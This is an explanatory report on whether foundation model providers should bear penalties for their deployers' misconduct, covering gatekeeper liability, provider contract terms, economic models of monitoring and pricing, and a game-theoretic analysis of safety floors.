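# Should foundation model providers bear penalties for the conduct of their downstream deployers?

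## Model providers, deployers and the forms a penalty can take

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The provider trains the model and supplies it to deployers, the businesses that build their own products on it. If a deployer breaks the law with its product, the authorities normally pursue the deployer. An upstream penalty is a sanction, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, that a supplier faces because of what its customer did. Card-payment banks, securities brokers and exporters already face such penalties, and lawyers and legislators are now debating whether model providers should too.

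Suppose three people set up a firm that offers help with debts. They pay a model provider about $6,000 over a year for access and build a chat service that poses as a team of advisers. The service persuades 400 people to pay $1,000 each, up front, for negotiations with creditors that never take place. When the police arrive, the firm has $20,000 in the bank and its owners have left the country. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that it can't be made to pay for the harm it causes because it has too little money, is abroad or can't be found. The victims have lost $400,000, and the only party within reach that could repay them is the company whose model wrote the messages. That company had no part in the plan and may never have heard of the firm.

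### The supply chain

There are usually more than two parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped to fund, describes a chain that starts with the developer of the model. One or more deployers then adapt it, in sequence or in parallel. Next come the user, who generates output with it, and the recipient, who is affected by the output but had no part in producing it. Developers know their models' limits and failure modes but not what people will do with them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically able, yet they shape the model for the setting where harm occurs. Reed and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to place the whole burden on any one party. But their argument is about AI systems that act unexpectedly, and it fits fraud less well. The owners of the debt firm knew exactly what they were doing, and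 only the provider was unaware.

Legal systems define these terms differently. Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever develops it and a "deployer" is a business that uses it, so the debt firm could be a provider. This report uses "deployer" for any business that builds or runs its own product on somebody else's model.

A cloud company often stands between the model provider and the deployer. Several of the leading developers work in close partnership with a few cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A deployer that buys through a cloud reseller may still have a contract with the provider. In March 2024, for example, customers who used Anthropic's models through Google's Vertex platform contracted with Anthropic itself, under separate terms (Anthropic, 2024).

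How the model reaches the deployer matters more for penalties. With hosted access, usually through a programming interface (API), the model runs on computers belonging to the provider or a cloud company, which can log each request and refuse later ones. With open weights, the deployer downloads the model's parameters and runs them wherever it likes. The provider can attach a licence that forbids fraud, but it cannot see or stop a breach. If the debt firm had used a downloaded model, the provider would have learned about the fraud from news reports.

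### Damages, fines and whose wrong it was

Arguments about AI liability often mix up two questions: who collects the money, and whose conduct triggers the payment.

Damages go to victims and are based on their loss, which here is $400,000. A fine goes to the state, which can set it higher or lower than the loss to deter misconduct. The state can also suspend a licence or restrict a business. The debt firm's clients might get nothing from even a large fine on the provider.

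A provider can owe duties for its own conduct, such as testing its model before release or disclosing known faults, and it can break them even when no deployer has done anything wrong. Ramakrishnan is mainly concerned with this kind of responsibility. When a model behaves much as a human criminal would, he wants courts to let the victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. He also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that only they are in a position to find. But the debt firm's model need not have malfunctioned. It wrote polite, persuasive messages about debt, as it would have for an honest adviser.

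This report concerns upstream penalties, which a provider bears because a deployer did something wrong. These can be hard to distinguish from penalties for the provider's own conduct. For example, a know-your-customer rule requires providers to verify who their customers are. A fine for skipping that check penalizes the provider's own conduct if a regulator can impose it when no customer has harmed anyone, but it is an upstream penalty if the regulator can impose it only after a customer has defrauded someone.

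### From intentional help to strict liability

Rules differ in how much the provider must have done, or failed to do, before it is liable. The narrowest rule requires intentional help. An employee of the provider would have to know about the debt scheme and, say, tune the scripts to make them more convincing. A provider that signs up customers through a web form will almost never meet that test.

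A knowledge rule covers more. If a victim's complaint reaches the provider after 300 people have paid, and the provider leaves the account open, it might be liable for the $100,000 lost by the last 100 victims. Some versions also cover a provider that had reason to know about the misconduct.

If liability depends on knowledge, a company that reads its customers' traffic takes on a risk it could avoid by not looking. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) recounts two American defamation cases against early online services that illustrate the problem. CompuServe won in 1991 because the court saw it as a passive distributor with no reason to know what a newsletter in its library contained. Prodigy lost in 1995 because it had sold itself as a family service and screened out objectionable posts, so the court treated it as a publisher, with heavier responsibility for whatever remained.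 The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the ruling by statute in 1996, but the same problem arises wherever liability depends on what a company knows.

Liability for failure to supervise deals with this by making the penalty depend on the provider's procedures, such as whether it checked who owned the debt firm and whether anyone read complaints and followed them up. If it did these things and the owners lied well, the provider pays nothing even though the fraud succeeded. If it had no such procedures, it could face a penalty for the whole fraud from the first victim on, even if it didn't know about the fraud. Somebody has to decide what counts as a reasonable procedure, which is difficult in an industry with little settled practice.

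Under strict liability, the provider pays for harm its deployers cause, no matter how many precautions the provider took. The usual model is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for its employees' wrongs. A FindLaw article makes the economic case that even a firm that cannot control how carefully its agents behave will not take on too much risky business if it faces the full expected cost of their wrongs. A provider facing that cost might charge small, unknown deployers more or turn them away.

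The AI literature is also divided between these last two rules, mostly over harms from the models themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI think tank, backs strict liability for developers of the most advanced models, partly because victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, a fault-based standard, because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. His point seems to apply well to deployers' wrongs too. Most businesses that buy access to a model are not frauds, and a provider that pays for every fraud but captures only part of the value of honest use has a reason to serve too few customers. Economists have modelled this trade-off formally. The problem of proof applies less fully here, since a regulator, unlike a cheated debtor, can demand a provider's customer files.

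### What the contracts provide today

Where no statute applies, providers and deployers settle much of this by contract. Nearly every provider has a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) traces the practice back to public-access computers, websites and digital platforms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, customers must follow the usage policy and cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users has broken the policy, and it is not liable for losses the suspension causes. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes the customer responsible for everything end users do through its application and also allows suspension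 for violations.

So the provider of a hosted model can already cut off the debt firm's access, but it has no contractual duty to the victims to do so. In other industries, regulators have turned such powers into duties. *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that require firms to reserve a right to inspect their business partners and to pressure or punish those they catch in a violation. It also warns that badly designed rules of this kind create a large area of unaccountable private authority.

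The contracts also allocate financial losses through liability caps and indemnities. A cap limits what one party can recover from the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's legal losses. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in October 2023. All five supplied their services "as is" and disclaimed warranties. Anthropic required the widest indemnity. Its business customers had to cover it against essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had followed every rule.

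That finding is out of date. Anthropic issued new commercial terms, effective January 2024, and its current indemnity is much narrower.

| Terms | Cap on liability between the parties | Third-party claims that the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, survey of October 2023 | $200 or less, or the price paid (four of five companies in the table, all five in the text) | Anthropic: essentially any claim related to access. The other four: use in breach of the terms, with some also covering the customer's content |
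| Anthropic, November 2026 | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Claims related to the customer's inputs and data, or to use that violates the usage policy or certain other restrictions |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event | Claims related to use in breach of the agreement, to the customer's own application or to its content |

If the Institute read the 2023 terms correctly, Anthropic and OpenAI have since roughly swapped positions on when customers must indemnify them. If an honest debt charity's chatbot gives a client bad advice and the client sues, OpenAI's 2025 wording requires the charity to cover OpenAI, because the claim relates to the charity's application. Anthropic's wording requires this only if the claim relates to the charity's inputs or to a breach. OpenAI has since adopted a version dated January 1, 2026, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks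 such documents, reports that the cap is still 12 months' fees. Both companies exempt indemnities from the cap and now promise to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists the exceptions to Anthropic's promise, which include wilful misconduct and violations of law.

These contract terms don't help much with the debt firm. The cap, about $6,000 here, limits what the firm and the provider can claim from each other, but it does not bind the victims, who signed nothing with the provider. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the legal research group LawAI favors giving companies wide freedom to allocate liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who had no chance to bargain. The indemnity is of little use because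 the firm may owe the provider the full $400,000 but has only $20,000.

An indemnity is a real burden only for solvent deployers. This lends some support to the Future of Life Institute's complaint, repeated in July 2026, that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms with little ability to test or repair the model. Some legislative proposals would void such clauses. Even if the clauses remain enforceable, they might not shift a provider's penalty to the deployer. Anthropic's indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law, so a provider on those terms that broke a statutory duty to supervise would probably bear the cost itself. OpenAI's 2025 clause has no matching exception to protect the customer.

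### When to penalise a party that could have prevented the wrong

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on parties who were not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might have prevented the wrong. He called this gatekeeper liability when the third party can disrupt the wrong by withholding its cooperation. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the classic examples. A provider of hosted access fits the definition because it can close the deployer's account, but a provider of open weights has nothing left to withhold once the deployer has downloaded the model.

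Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain quotes:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else it could take its business.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

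He also counted the burden on innocent third parties, because a company that must guard against bad customers becomes harder for good ones to deal with.

The debt firm easily meets the condition about deterrence because its owners are abroad and its bank account is nearly empty. The provider's private incentives are mixed. Bad publicity hurts it, but the firm's victims are not its customers, and it keeps collecting fees until someone closes the firm's account. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists financial dependence on clients among the well-known flaws of gatekeeping. That flaw looks milder here than in auditing, where one client can matter a great deal to the auditor, because no large provider depends on a $6,000 account.

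The case for a penalty looks weakest on reliability. If one provider closes the account, the owners can open another elsewhere or download an open model, and writing plausible messages about debt does not require the best model available. Reliability is easier to achieve for wrongs that need abilities found only in a few hosted models. Detection is also difficult, because the fraud was that negotiations never happened, which would not be visible in a chat log. How much a provider can observe varies with the kind of wrong.

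Kraakman also distinguished the jobs a gatekeeper might do. In Zittrain's summary, a bouncer turns people away on simple criteria, a chaperone watches and influences a client through a long relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. A model provider acts as a bouncer when it checks identities at sign-up, but a demanding duty to supervise customers it has never met would make it closer to a chaperone.

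Tuch doubts that policymakers can often show that gatekeeper liability is worth having. Combined with direct liability, it has to deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. He nonetheless supports Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels's proposal to build on the whistleblower's role. Gatekeepers would report suspicions to a regulator, as banks do with money laundering, and in return receive immunity if they acted in good faith.

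The difficulty is deciding how broad the immunity should be. If it is narrow, a provider that reports the debt firm has created a record of its own suspicions, which a court may later treat as a sign that it should have investigated further. If it is broad, the provider can file the report and stop investigating. Tuch's own suggestion is that gatekeepers on the same transaction share information, because each may suspect nothing until it sees what the others have. The debt firm's provider had the messages and the firm's bank had the payments, and either set of records alone could look like that of an ordinary business.

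## The economics of penalising a supplier for its customers' wrongs

Whether a penalty on the provider does any good depends first on how much the deployer can pay. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) analysed this question for dangerous products in a competitive market, with guns as their main example. The owner of a gun can store it safely, and the manufacturer can fit a lock. Making the manufacturer liable adds nothing if buyers have enough money to pay for any injury they cause and the law makes them pay. Those buyers will handle the product carefully, pay extra for worthwhile safety features, and buy only when the product is worth more to them than its full cost, including injuries.

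Suppose a deployer is liable for the 100 of harm its product will cause to other people. If it has assets of more than 100, it will launch only if the launch is worth at least 100 to it. If it has assets of 30, it will launch a product worth 60, because it can't lose more than 30, and society as a whole ends up 40 worse off. It also takes too little care. A safeguard that costs 5 and prevents the harm one time in ten spares other people 10 of harm on average, but it saves the deployer only 3, so the deployer won't buy it. This is the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell formalised in 1986.

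Raising the fine doesn't help, because the deployer still has only 30 to lose. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, gives this as one reason states enlist gatekeepers. When higher fines stop working, the police have to catch more wrongdoers, which is expensive, and a private company closer to the customer may catch them for less.

Hay and Spier propose residual liability, under which the deployer pays the 30 it has and the provider pays the other 70. In a competitive market the provider adds 70 to its price, so the deployer faces the full cost of 100 and drops the product worth 60. The provider also has a reason to make its model safer. If it can build in the same safeguard for 5, it saves 7 and its customer saves 3. The deployer still takes too little care, because its own safeguard saves it only 3. Even so, Hay and Spier proved that no other strict liability rule does better,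 as long as all customers have the same wealth and are equally likely to cause harm.

### Customers who differ

Customers are rarely alike, and Hay and Spier give an example in which residual liability makes the outcome much worse as a result. A product costs $10 to make. Of the buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer isn't liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. This is the best outcome, because even the harmful buyers value the product at a penny more than the production cost plus the harm they cause. If the manufacturer is liable, the average harm of $3 per buyer raises the price to $13, a cent more than the safe buyers will pay. Once they leave, the price rises to $310. The harmful buyers still buy at that price, so the manufacturer loses 99% of its customers and no harm is prevented.

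The same mechanism applies in less extreme cases. The supplier's price reflects the average harm its customers cause, when it should reflect the harm caused by those who would leave if the price rose slightly. Residual liability improves on making customers alone liable if harmful customers are the first to leave as the price rises, but it may do more harm than good if they are the last. A court could correct for this by scaling down the damages the supplier pays, but it would need to know how each group of customers responds to price.

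Differences in customers' wealth cause a separate problem. When the price includes the supplier's liability, a solvent customer pays for harm twice, through the price and again in damages if something goes wrong. In Hay and Spier's model, suppliers attract these customers with a safer, more expensive version that insolvent customers don't want, and some of the added safety costs more than it's worth. The distortion disappears if the supplier can tell who is solvent and charge accordingly. A provider of hosted access deals with each deployer directly and can ask for financial accounts or a credit check, so it may have less of this problem than a gun maker.

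### Compulsory insurance

The law could instead require deployers to buy liability insurance. The deployer with assets of 30 would need cover for the remaining 70 before it launched, and the premium would bring its total cost to 100, as residual liability does. Hay and Spier note that manufacturer liability already amounts to an insurance policy bundled with the product.

They see two weaknesses in a separate insurance policy. First, it does not by itself make the deployer more careful or give the provider a reason to build a safer model. Second, if insurers can't tell careful deployers from careless ones, they have to charge both the average premium, which brings back the pricing problem. An insurer may be better than a model provider at telling them apart, since assessing risk is its business. But insurance is badly suited to fraud. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongs,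 and the owners of the debt firm would not have bought one unless somebody had asked to see the certificate. The provider is the obvious party to ask for it, which would still be an upstream duty, although a much lighter one than monitoring deployers.

### Higher prices and excessive caution

After the collapse of Enron, Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, applied similar reasoning to accountants, underwriters and lawyers. Liability makes them charge more, and Hamdani warned that the higher price "may drive out only law-abiding clients" and leave those who plan a fraud. The debt firm, for example, took in $400,000 with about $6,000 worth of access, so it could have paid ten times the price and still made a large profit, whereas an honest debt charity might have given up if the price had doubled.

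Liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients, and Hamdani saw the choice of rule as a trade-off between this benefit and the damage to the market. But monitoring can also go too far. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002), an earlier article on internet providers, uses the example of Yale University. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale because students were using its network to swap music through Napster, and Yale promptly blocked Napster. Yale faced the legal risk, but its students bore most of the loss from the block, including the loss of any lawful use. Hamdani concluded that full strict liability leads such intermediaries to censor too much.

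The problem is smaller when the intermediary loses money on everything it removes. An auction site that earns a commission on each sale has interests much closer to its sellers' than Yale's were to its students'. A model provider that charges by usage is more like the auction site, though its fee may be only a small part of the model's value to an honest deployer.

Hamdani suggested three remedies. The first is strict liability with reduced penalties, which works only for intermediaries that lose money on what they block. The second is regulating the contract between the intermediary and its customers. The third is for the state itself to set the right level of monitoring, through regulation or a negligence rule.

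### How much monitoring a penalty produces

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform's pricing and monitoring together. Their model is of online platforms, but it fits hosted AI access if the provider is treated as the platform and deployers as the businesses that use it. In the model, harmful deployers gain more from access than honest ones do, but they cause more harm than they gain. The provider sets a price and decides how hard to look for harmful deployers. A deployer signs up if its gain covers the price plus any damages it expects to pay.

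Suppose one deployer in ten is harmful, gains 12 from access and causes 20 of harm. Honest deployers gain 10 and cause no harm. No deployer pays damages. A provider without competitors charges 10, the most that honest deployers will pay. It can't get rid of the harmful ones by raising the price, because at 11 the honest deployers leave and the harmful ones stay. For the same reason, it can't pass a penalty on to its customers, so all it can do is monitor them.

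Detecting a share *e* of the harmful deployers costs *e*² for every deployer that signs up, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Blocking a harmful deployer prevents 20 of harm and destroys 12 of gain, which leaves society 8 better off. The provider sees it differently. It loses 10 in revenue and avoids the penalty *P*, which it owes for each harmful deployer it fails to block. Per deployer, the net benefits of monitoring are:

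- for society, 0.1 × 8 × *e* − *e*², which is greatest at *e* = 0.4;
- for the provider, 0.1 × (*P* − 10) × *e* − *e*², which is greatest at *e* = (*P* − 10)/20 if *P* is above 10, and at zero otherwise.

The table gives the results for 1,000 deployers, 100 of them harmful.

| Penalty for each harmful deployer missed | Harmful deployers blocked | Benefit to society before monitoring costs | Cost of monitoring | Net benefit |
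|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 20 | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| 18 | 40 | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| 20 (the full harm) | 50 | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| 26 | 80 | 640 | 640 | 0 |

A penalty of 10 or less changes nothing, because the provider earns at least that much from a harmful deployer. For frauds like the debt firm, this threshold is very low. A penalty of more than 1.5% of the harm would have exceeded the fees the firm paid, making it unprofitable to serve.

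The best penalty is 18 rather than 20 because the provider ignores the profit a harmful deployer loses when it is cut off. That deployer gains 12 and pays 10, so it loses a profit of 2. In Hua and Spier's general result, the best penalty on the provider equals the harm, minus the damages the deployer pays, minus the deployer's profit.

The wrongdoer's profit of 2 matters only if it counts as a benefit to society. Hua and Spier count everyone's gains equally. Hay and Spier acknowledge that how to treat a criminal's gains is debatable. If we leave the profit out, society gains 10 from each block, the best share to detect is 50%, and the best penalty is the full 20. Leaving it out seems right for the debt firm, whose profit was its clients' money. The discount makes more sense for a careless deployer with a useful product.

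Either way, charging the full harm is a small mistake in this example, since it yields 150 instead of 160, whereas no penalty yields nothing. The cost of the extra monitoring cancels the entire benefit only once the penalty reaches 26, which is 30% more than the harm. Unlike damages, a fine might be that large.

The authority that sets the penalty does not need to know what monitoring costs. If the cost halved, a penalty of 18 would lead the provider to detect 80% of harmful deployers, which would then be the best share to detect. This is an advantage where the technology changes quickly. It also fits Spier and Van Loo's (2025) argument that economics no longer justifies a broad liability shield for online platforms, partly because platforms can now monitor automatically.

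### Small payments from deployers

If harmful deployers have to pay even a small part of the harm themselves, the provider can stop needing to monitor. Suppose each pays 4 in damages. Access is then worth only 8 to it, so the price of 10 keeps it out. The provider doesn't want to cut its price to 8 to win these customers back, because it would earn 2 less from every honest deployer.

The provider prefers to keep harmful deployers only within a narrow range. If they pay 2.5, they will buy access at up to 9.5. Without a penalty, the provider lowers its price to 9.5, because serving everyone at that price earns more than serving only the honest nine-tenths at 10. A penalty of 5 on the provider is enough to prevent this. When harmful deployers pay more than 3, the provider prefers to keep them out even without a penalty.

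A non-refundable sign-up fee can have a similar effect on deployers with no assets. Hua and Spier show that if the provider charges its whole price up front, a harmful deployer risks losing the fee when the provider detects it. With a fee of 10, a detection rate just above one in six is enough to make harmful deployers expect to lose money by signing up. All 100 of them stay away, and society gains about 770 instead of 160. Without liability, the provider won't do this because it prefers to keep their business, but it will if it faces a penalty equal to the full harm. The model leaves out one drawback, which is that a small honest company may not be able to raise the fee before it has any customers.

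### Blocking the wrong deployers

Monitoring can also block honest deployers by mistake. When Hua and Spier include such errors in an extension of their model, the best penalty stays the same or rises. They reason that the provider is already reluctant to monitor because it loses revenue when it blocks an honest deployer. It also gets no credit for preventing whatever small harm that deployer would have caused.

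In the worked example, honest deployers cause no harm, so the best penalty stays at 18, but the best amount of monitoring falls. If the provider is one-twentieth as likely to block an honest deployer as a harmful one, the best share of harmful deployers to detect drops from 40% to 17.5%, and a penalty of 18 still leads the provider to detect that share.

This result depends on the provider's price capturing the honest deployer's entire gain, so that the provider and society lose the same amount from a mistaken block. In practice, many customers gain more than they pay. If honest deployers pay 10 for access and gain 15 from it on average, society loses 15 from each mistake while the provider loses only 10. At the same error rate, the best penalty is then a little under 16. The false-positives result is therefore a weak argument for heavier penalties on AI providers, whose honest customers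 probably gain very different amounts at the same prices. Hamdani's point about Yale applies to them too.

### Competition, consent and deployers' own care

Competition between providers can lower the best penalty. In Hua and Spier's model of two competing platforms, users can see how much each platform monitors and prefer the safer one, so the platforms have a reason to monitor even without liability. If the platforms are close substitutes, they may monitor too much. Some liability then reduces the excess, because users who expect compensation care less about which platform is safer.

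This probably doesn't carry over to AI. The platforms in the economic model compete for the potential victims, whereas foundation model providers mostly compete for deployers, the businesses that might do the harm. The debt firm's clients did not choose its model provider and probably couldn't have named it, so they could not reward a provider for being careful.

But they did choose the debt firm, and another part of the paper covers sales that need the victim's agreement. In those sales, buyers who expect harm pay less, so the provider earns less too and has its own reason to keep harmful deployers out. In the worked example, the best penalty falls from 18 to 16 if buyers foresee half of the harm, and to zero if they foresee nine-tenths. This assumes that buyers can see how much the provider monitors. If they can't, and clients of a chat service usually can't, the best penalty is still about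 17.9 even when they understand the average risk perfectly, because the provider could stop monitoring without losing a sale.

The worked example also treats deployers as harmful or honest by nature, although many could become safer by taking more care. Hua and Spier found that when deployers have few assets, they don't take more care, whatever penalty the provider faces, and the best penalty is the same as before. When deployers can pay for much of the harm, penalising the provider can be counterproductive. Without a penalty, the provider might charge a price low enough for careful deployers to profit, which would make care worthwhile. The penalty makes charging that lower price less attractive to the provider.

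Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, is more worried about this effect. In that model, a platform that can choose how to share liability with its sellers takes on none, because taking on any would reduce what sellers spend on safety. A law that forces the platform to accept some liability can help or hurt consumers, and is more likely to help if the platform has little market power. These results concern sellers who respond to the threat of damages, so they are relevant to established companies that build on a foundation model but not to the debt firm.

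Hua and Spier found that legal costs generally raise the best penalty when deployers have few assets, partly because fewer victims sue when suing is expensive. But if the cases cost more than the improvement in monitoring is worth, it may be best to impose no liability. Each of the debt firm's clients lost only $1,000, hardly enough to pay for a lawsuit, but a regulator could bring one case for all 400.

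### The fairness objection

These economic arguments don't answer the objection that nobody should be punished for somebody else's wrong. Economists treat a penalty mainly as a price, which a company can be charged without being guilty of anything. But a company that loses its licence will reasonably feel that the state has accused it of wrongdoing.

The objection is strongest when the supplier's only connection to the wrong is having sold a useful product. Hay and Spier raise the case of Timothy McVeigh, who bombed the federal building in Oklahoma City with fertiliser and diesel fuel in a rented truck. They ask whether the fertiliser manufacturer, the fuel company Conoco and the truck company Ryder should all have been liable for the 168 deaths, and leave the question open. A fraud committed with AI also has several suppliers, including the model provider, the cloud company and the chipmaker,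 and all of them would be liable if contributing to the harm were enough.

The usual reply is that the supplier is penalised for its own failure. Huang cites the bank HSBC, which had to pay $85 million for inadequate monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing, without anyone needing to show that it shared its customers' aims. The cement company Lafarge paid $780 million for a worse offence, conspiring to support terrorist organisations, to which it pleaded guilty. Thompson (2020) argues in *Beyond Gatekeeping* that internet intermediaries owe "responsible efforts, not perfection", and compares them to journalists, who may make mistakes if they try responsibly to avoid them.

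This reply supports liability for failure to supervise, but not strict liability. In the worked example, a provider that monitors exactly as much as it should still misses 60 of the 100 harmful deployers, and under strict liability it pays 18 for each of them, even though there is nothing it should have done differently. One can still fairly call damages a cost of doing business, but that description fits a revoked licence poorly.

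A supervision rule also works with a smaller penalty. Suppose the law requires procedures good enough to detect 40% of harmful deployers, and penalises only providers that fall short. Complying costs the provider 0.56 per deployer, of which 0.16 is monitoring and 0.40 is lost revenue. A penalty of 6 for each harmful deployer is enough to make it comply, compared with 18 under strict liability. A larger penalty does not cause excessive monitoring, provided the standard is clear, because a provider that meets it pays no penalty. But the regulator has to know that 40% is the right figure. Under strict liability it would need to know only the harm and the wrongdoer's profit, and could leave the provider to work out the detection rate.

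## What happens when only deployers must meet a safety standard

Legislators could also require only deployers to make their products safe, since a deployer decides what its product is for and is usually the last business to work on it before the public uses it. But *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to show that such a rule can make products less safe than having no rule at all. The provider may cut back its own safety work because it knows the deployer will have to make up the difference.

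### Two firms building one product

In their game, a provider and a deployer build a product in turn:

1. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, or floors. The provider's floor applies to the AI model it hands over, and the deployer's floor applies to the finished product.
2. The provider decides how much to invest.
3. The deployer sees the result and can add to it but can't take anything away.
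4. The product earns revenue, which the two firms share in a fixed proportion.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

The firms invest in performance and in safety. Safety includes anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as filters or training against harmful output. Customers pay more for a product that performs better or is safer, so the firms invest something in safety even without a law. Costs are quadratic, so doubling the investment quadruples the cost. Two firms that split the work therefore spend less in total than one firm doing it all.

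The simplest version of the game, in the 2025 draft of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, has safety but no performance. Suppose the provider adds *x* units of safety and the deployer adds *y*. The product earns 2 for each unit, the firms split the revenue evenly, and each firm's cost is the square of what it adds. Then:

- the provider earns (*x* + *y*) − *x*²;
- the deployer earns (*x* + *y*) − *y*².

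Without rules, each firm adds 0.5 to safety, the point where a little more would cost it as much as it brought in. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm earns 0.75.

Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.9, which is below its current safety level of 1.0. If the provider adds nothing, the deployer has to supply the whole 0.9 itself. This costs the deployer 0.81 and leaves it with 0.09, which is still better than walking away. The provider earns 0.9 instead of 0.75, and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9. Before the rule, the provider had no reason to add nothing, because the deployer would have added only 0.5 and the provider would have earned only 0.5.

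In this example, any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 that applies only to the deployer lowers safety. Below 0.75, the provider does better by carrying on as before, and at 1.0 or above, the rule itself prevents safety from falling. A floor just above 0.75 lowers safety the most, by about a quarter. A regulator that based its standard on what most products already achieve could easily choose a floor in this range.

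The range is wider when the provider takes more of the revenue. It starts at about 0.61 if the provider gets 80%, and at 0.9 if it gets 20%.

### Floors for both firms

The results are better when the regulator sets suitable floors for both firms. The table uses the same costs and the same even split.

| Floor for provider | Floor for deployer | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider earns | Deployer earns |
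|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With floors of 0.6 and 1.2, the product is safer and both firms earn more than they would without rules, even though the rules only take options away. Without rules, both firms do too little safety work because neither takes into account the money its work earns for the other. They could agree to add 0.6 each, but the deployer moves last and would earn 0.85 by adding only 0.5. The provider would then earn 0.74, so it would go back to 0.5 as well. The floors hold both firms to the agreement, which is why Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device.

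Safety can fall even when both firms are regulated. With a floor of 0.2 for the provider and 0.9 for the deployer, the provider still cuts back and safety still falls to 0.9. Raising the provider's floor to 0.4 would prevent this, even though the provider contributes 0.5 without regulation. A floor that looks redundant can therefore be useful, because it limits how much the provider can cut back.

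A strict rule for deployers alone raises safety. With a floor of 1.2, the product reaches 1.2, but the provider adds only enough to keep the deployer in business, and the deployer earns nothing. In practice, a provider serves many deployers with different costs, and some would probably leave the market.

A minimum safety standard for the provider alone never backfires in this game. When the provider must add 0.6, the deployer still adds 0.5. This follows from assuming that an extra unit of safety is worth the same to the deployer however much the provider has added. In Zennyo's platform model, by contrast, sellers cut back on safety when the platform takes on liability.

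### How likely the effect is

Laufer and colleagues proved that a safety floor can backfire in the full game, which includes performance as well as safety, whenever costs are quadratic and the firms would invest in both without regulation. The proof covers many cases, but it doesn't show that the effect is common or large. The effect survived when the firms could renegotiate their revenue split after learning the rule, but it can be tiny. In one example from the draft, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49. In nearly 50,000 simulated games, the harmful floors fell in a narrow range and did modest damage, while a wider range of floors benefited both firms. Laufer and colleagues present no data on how real companies have responded to AI safety rules.

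The result also depends on what the firms can put in a contract. They can negotiate the revenue split, but the deployer can't pay the provider extra for a safer AI model. In the example with a floor of 0.9, the rule leaves the deployer 0.66 worse off and the provider only 0.15 better off. If the deployer could pay the provider 0.3 to go back to adding 0.5 to safety, the provider would end up with 1.05 and the deployer with 0.45. Both would prefer this deal, and safety would return to 1.0.

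A large hospital group might be able to negotiate something like this. A small company that signs up through a web form has to accept standard terms, but it can still switch providers. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition between providers could reduce backfiring, since deployers that must meet a standard would favour AI models that are already safe. Backfiring therefore seems most likely where deployers have few alternatives or can't tell how safe an AI model is.

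The game also leaves out the possibility that a deployer can't make up for what the provider left undone. It treats safety as a single quantity, so the deployer can always pay to cover the shortfall. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of a company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes. The company can test the summaries and arrange for people to review them, but it can't easily find vulnerabilities inherited from the underlying AI model. If the regulator can't find them either, the product may pass inspection with them still in it.

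### From safety floors to penalties

These results offer only limited support for penalising a provider when its deployer breaks the law, because everyone in the game obeys the rules or leaves the market. The game also has no victims, no chance events and no need for monitoring. The debt firm would have ignored a safety floor, so Hua and Spier's model of monitoring is more useful for firms like it.

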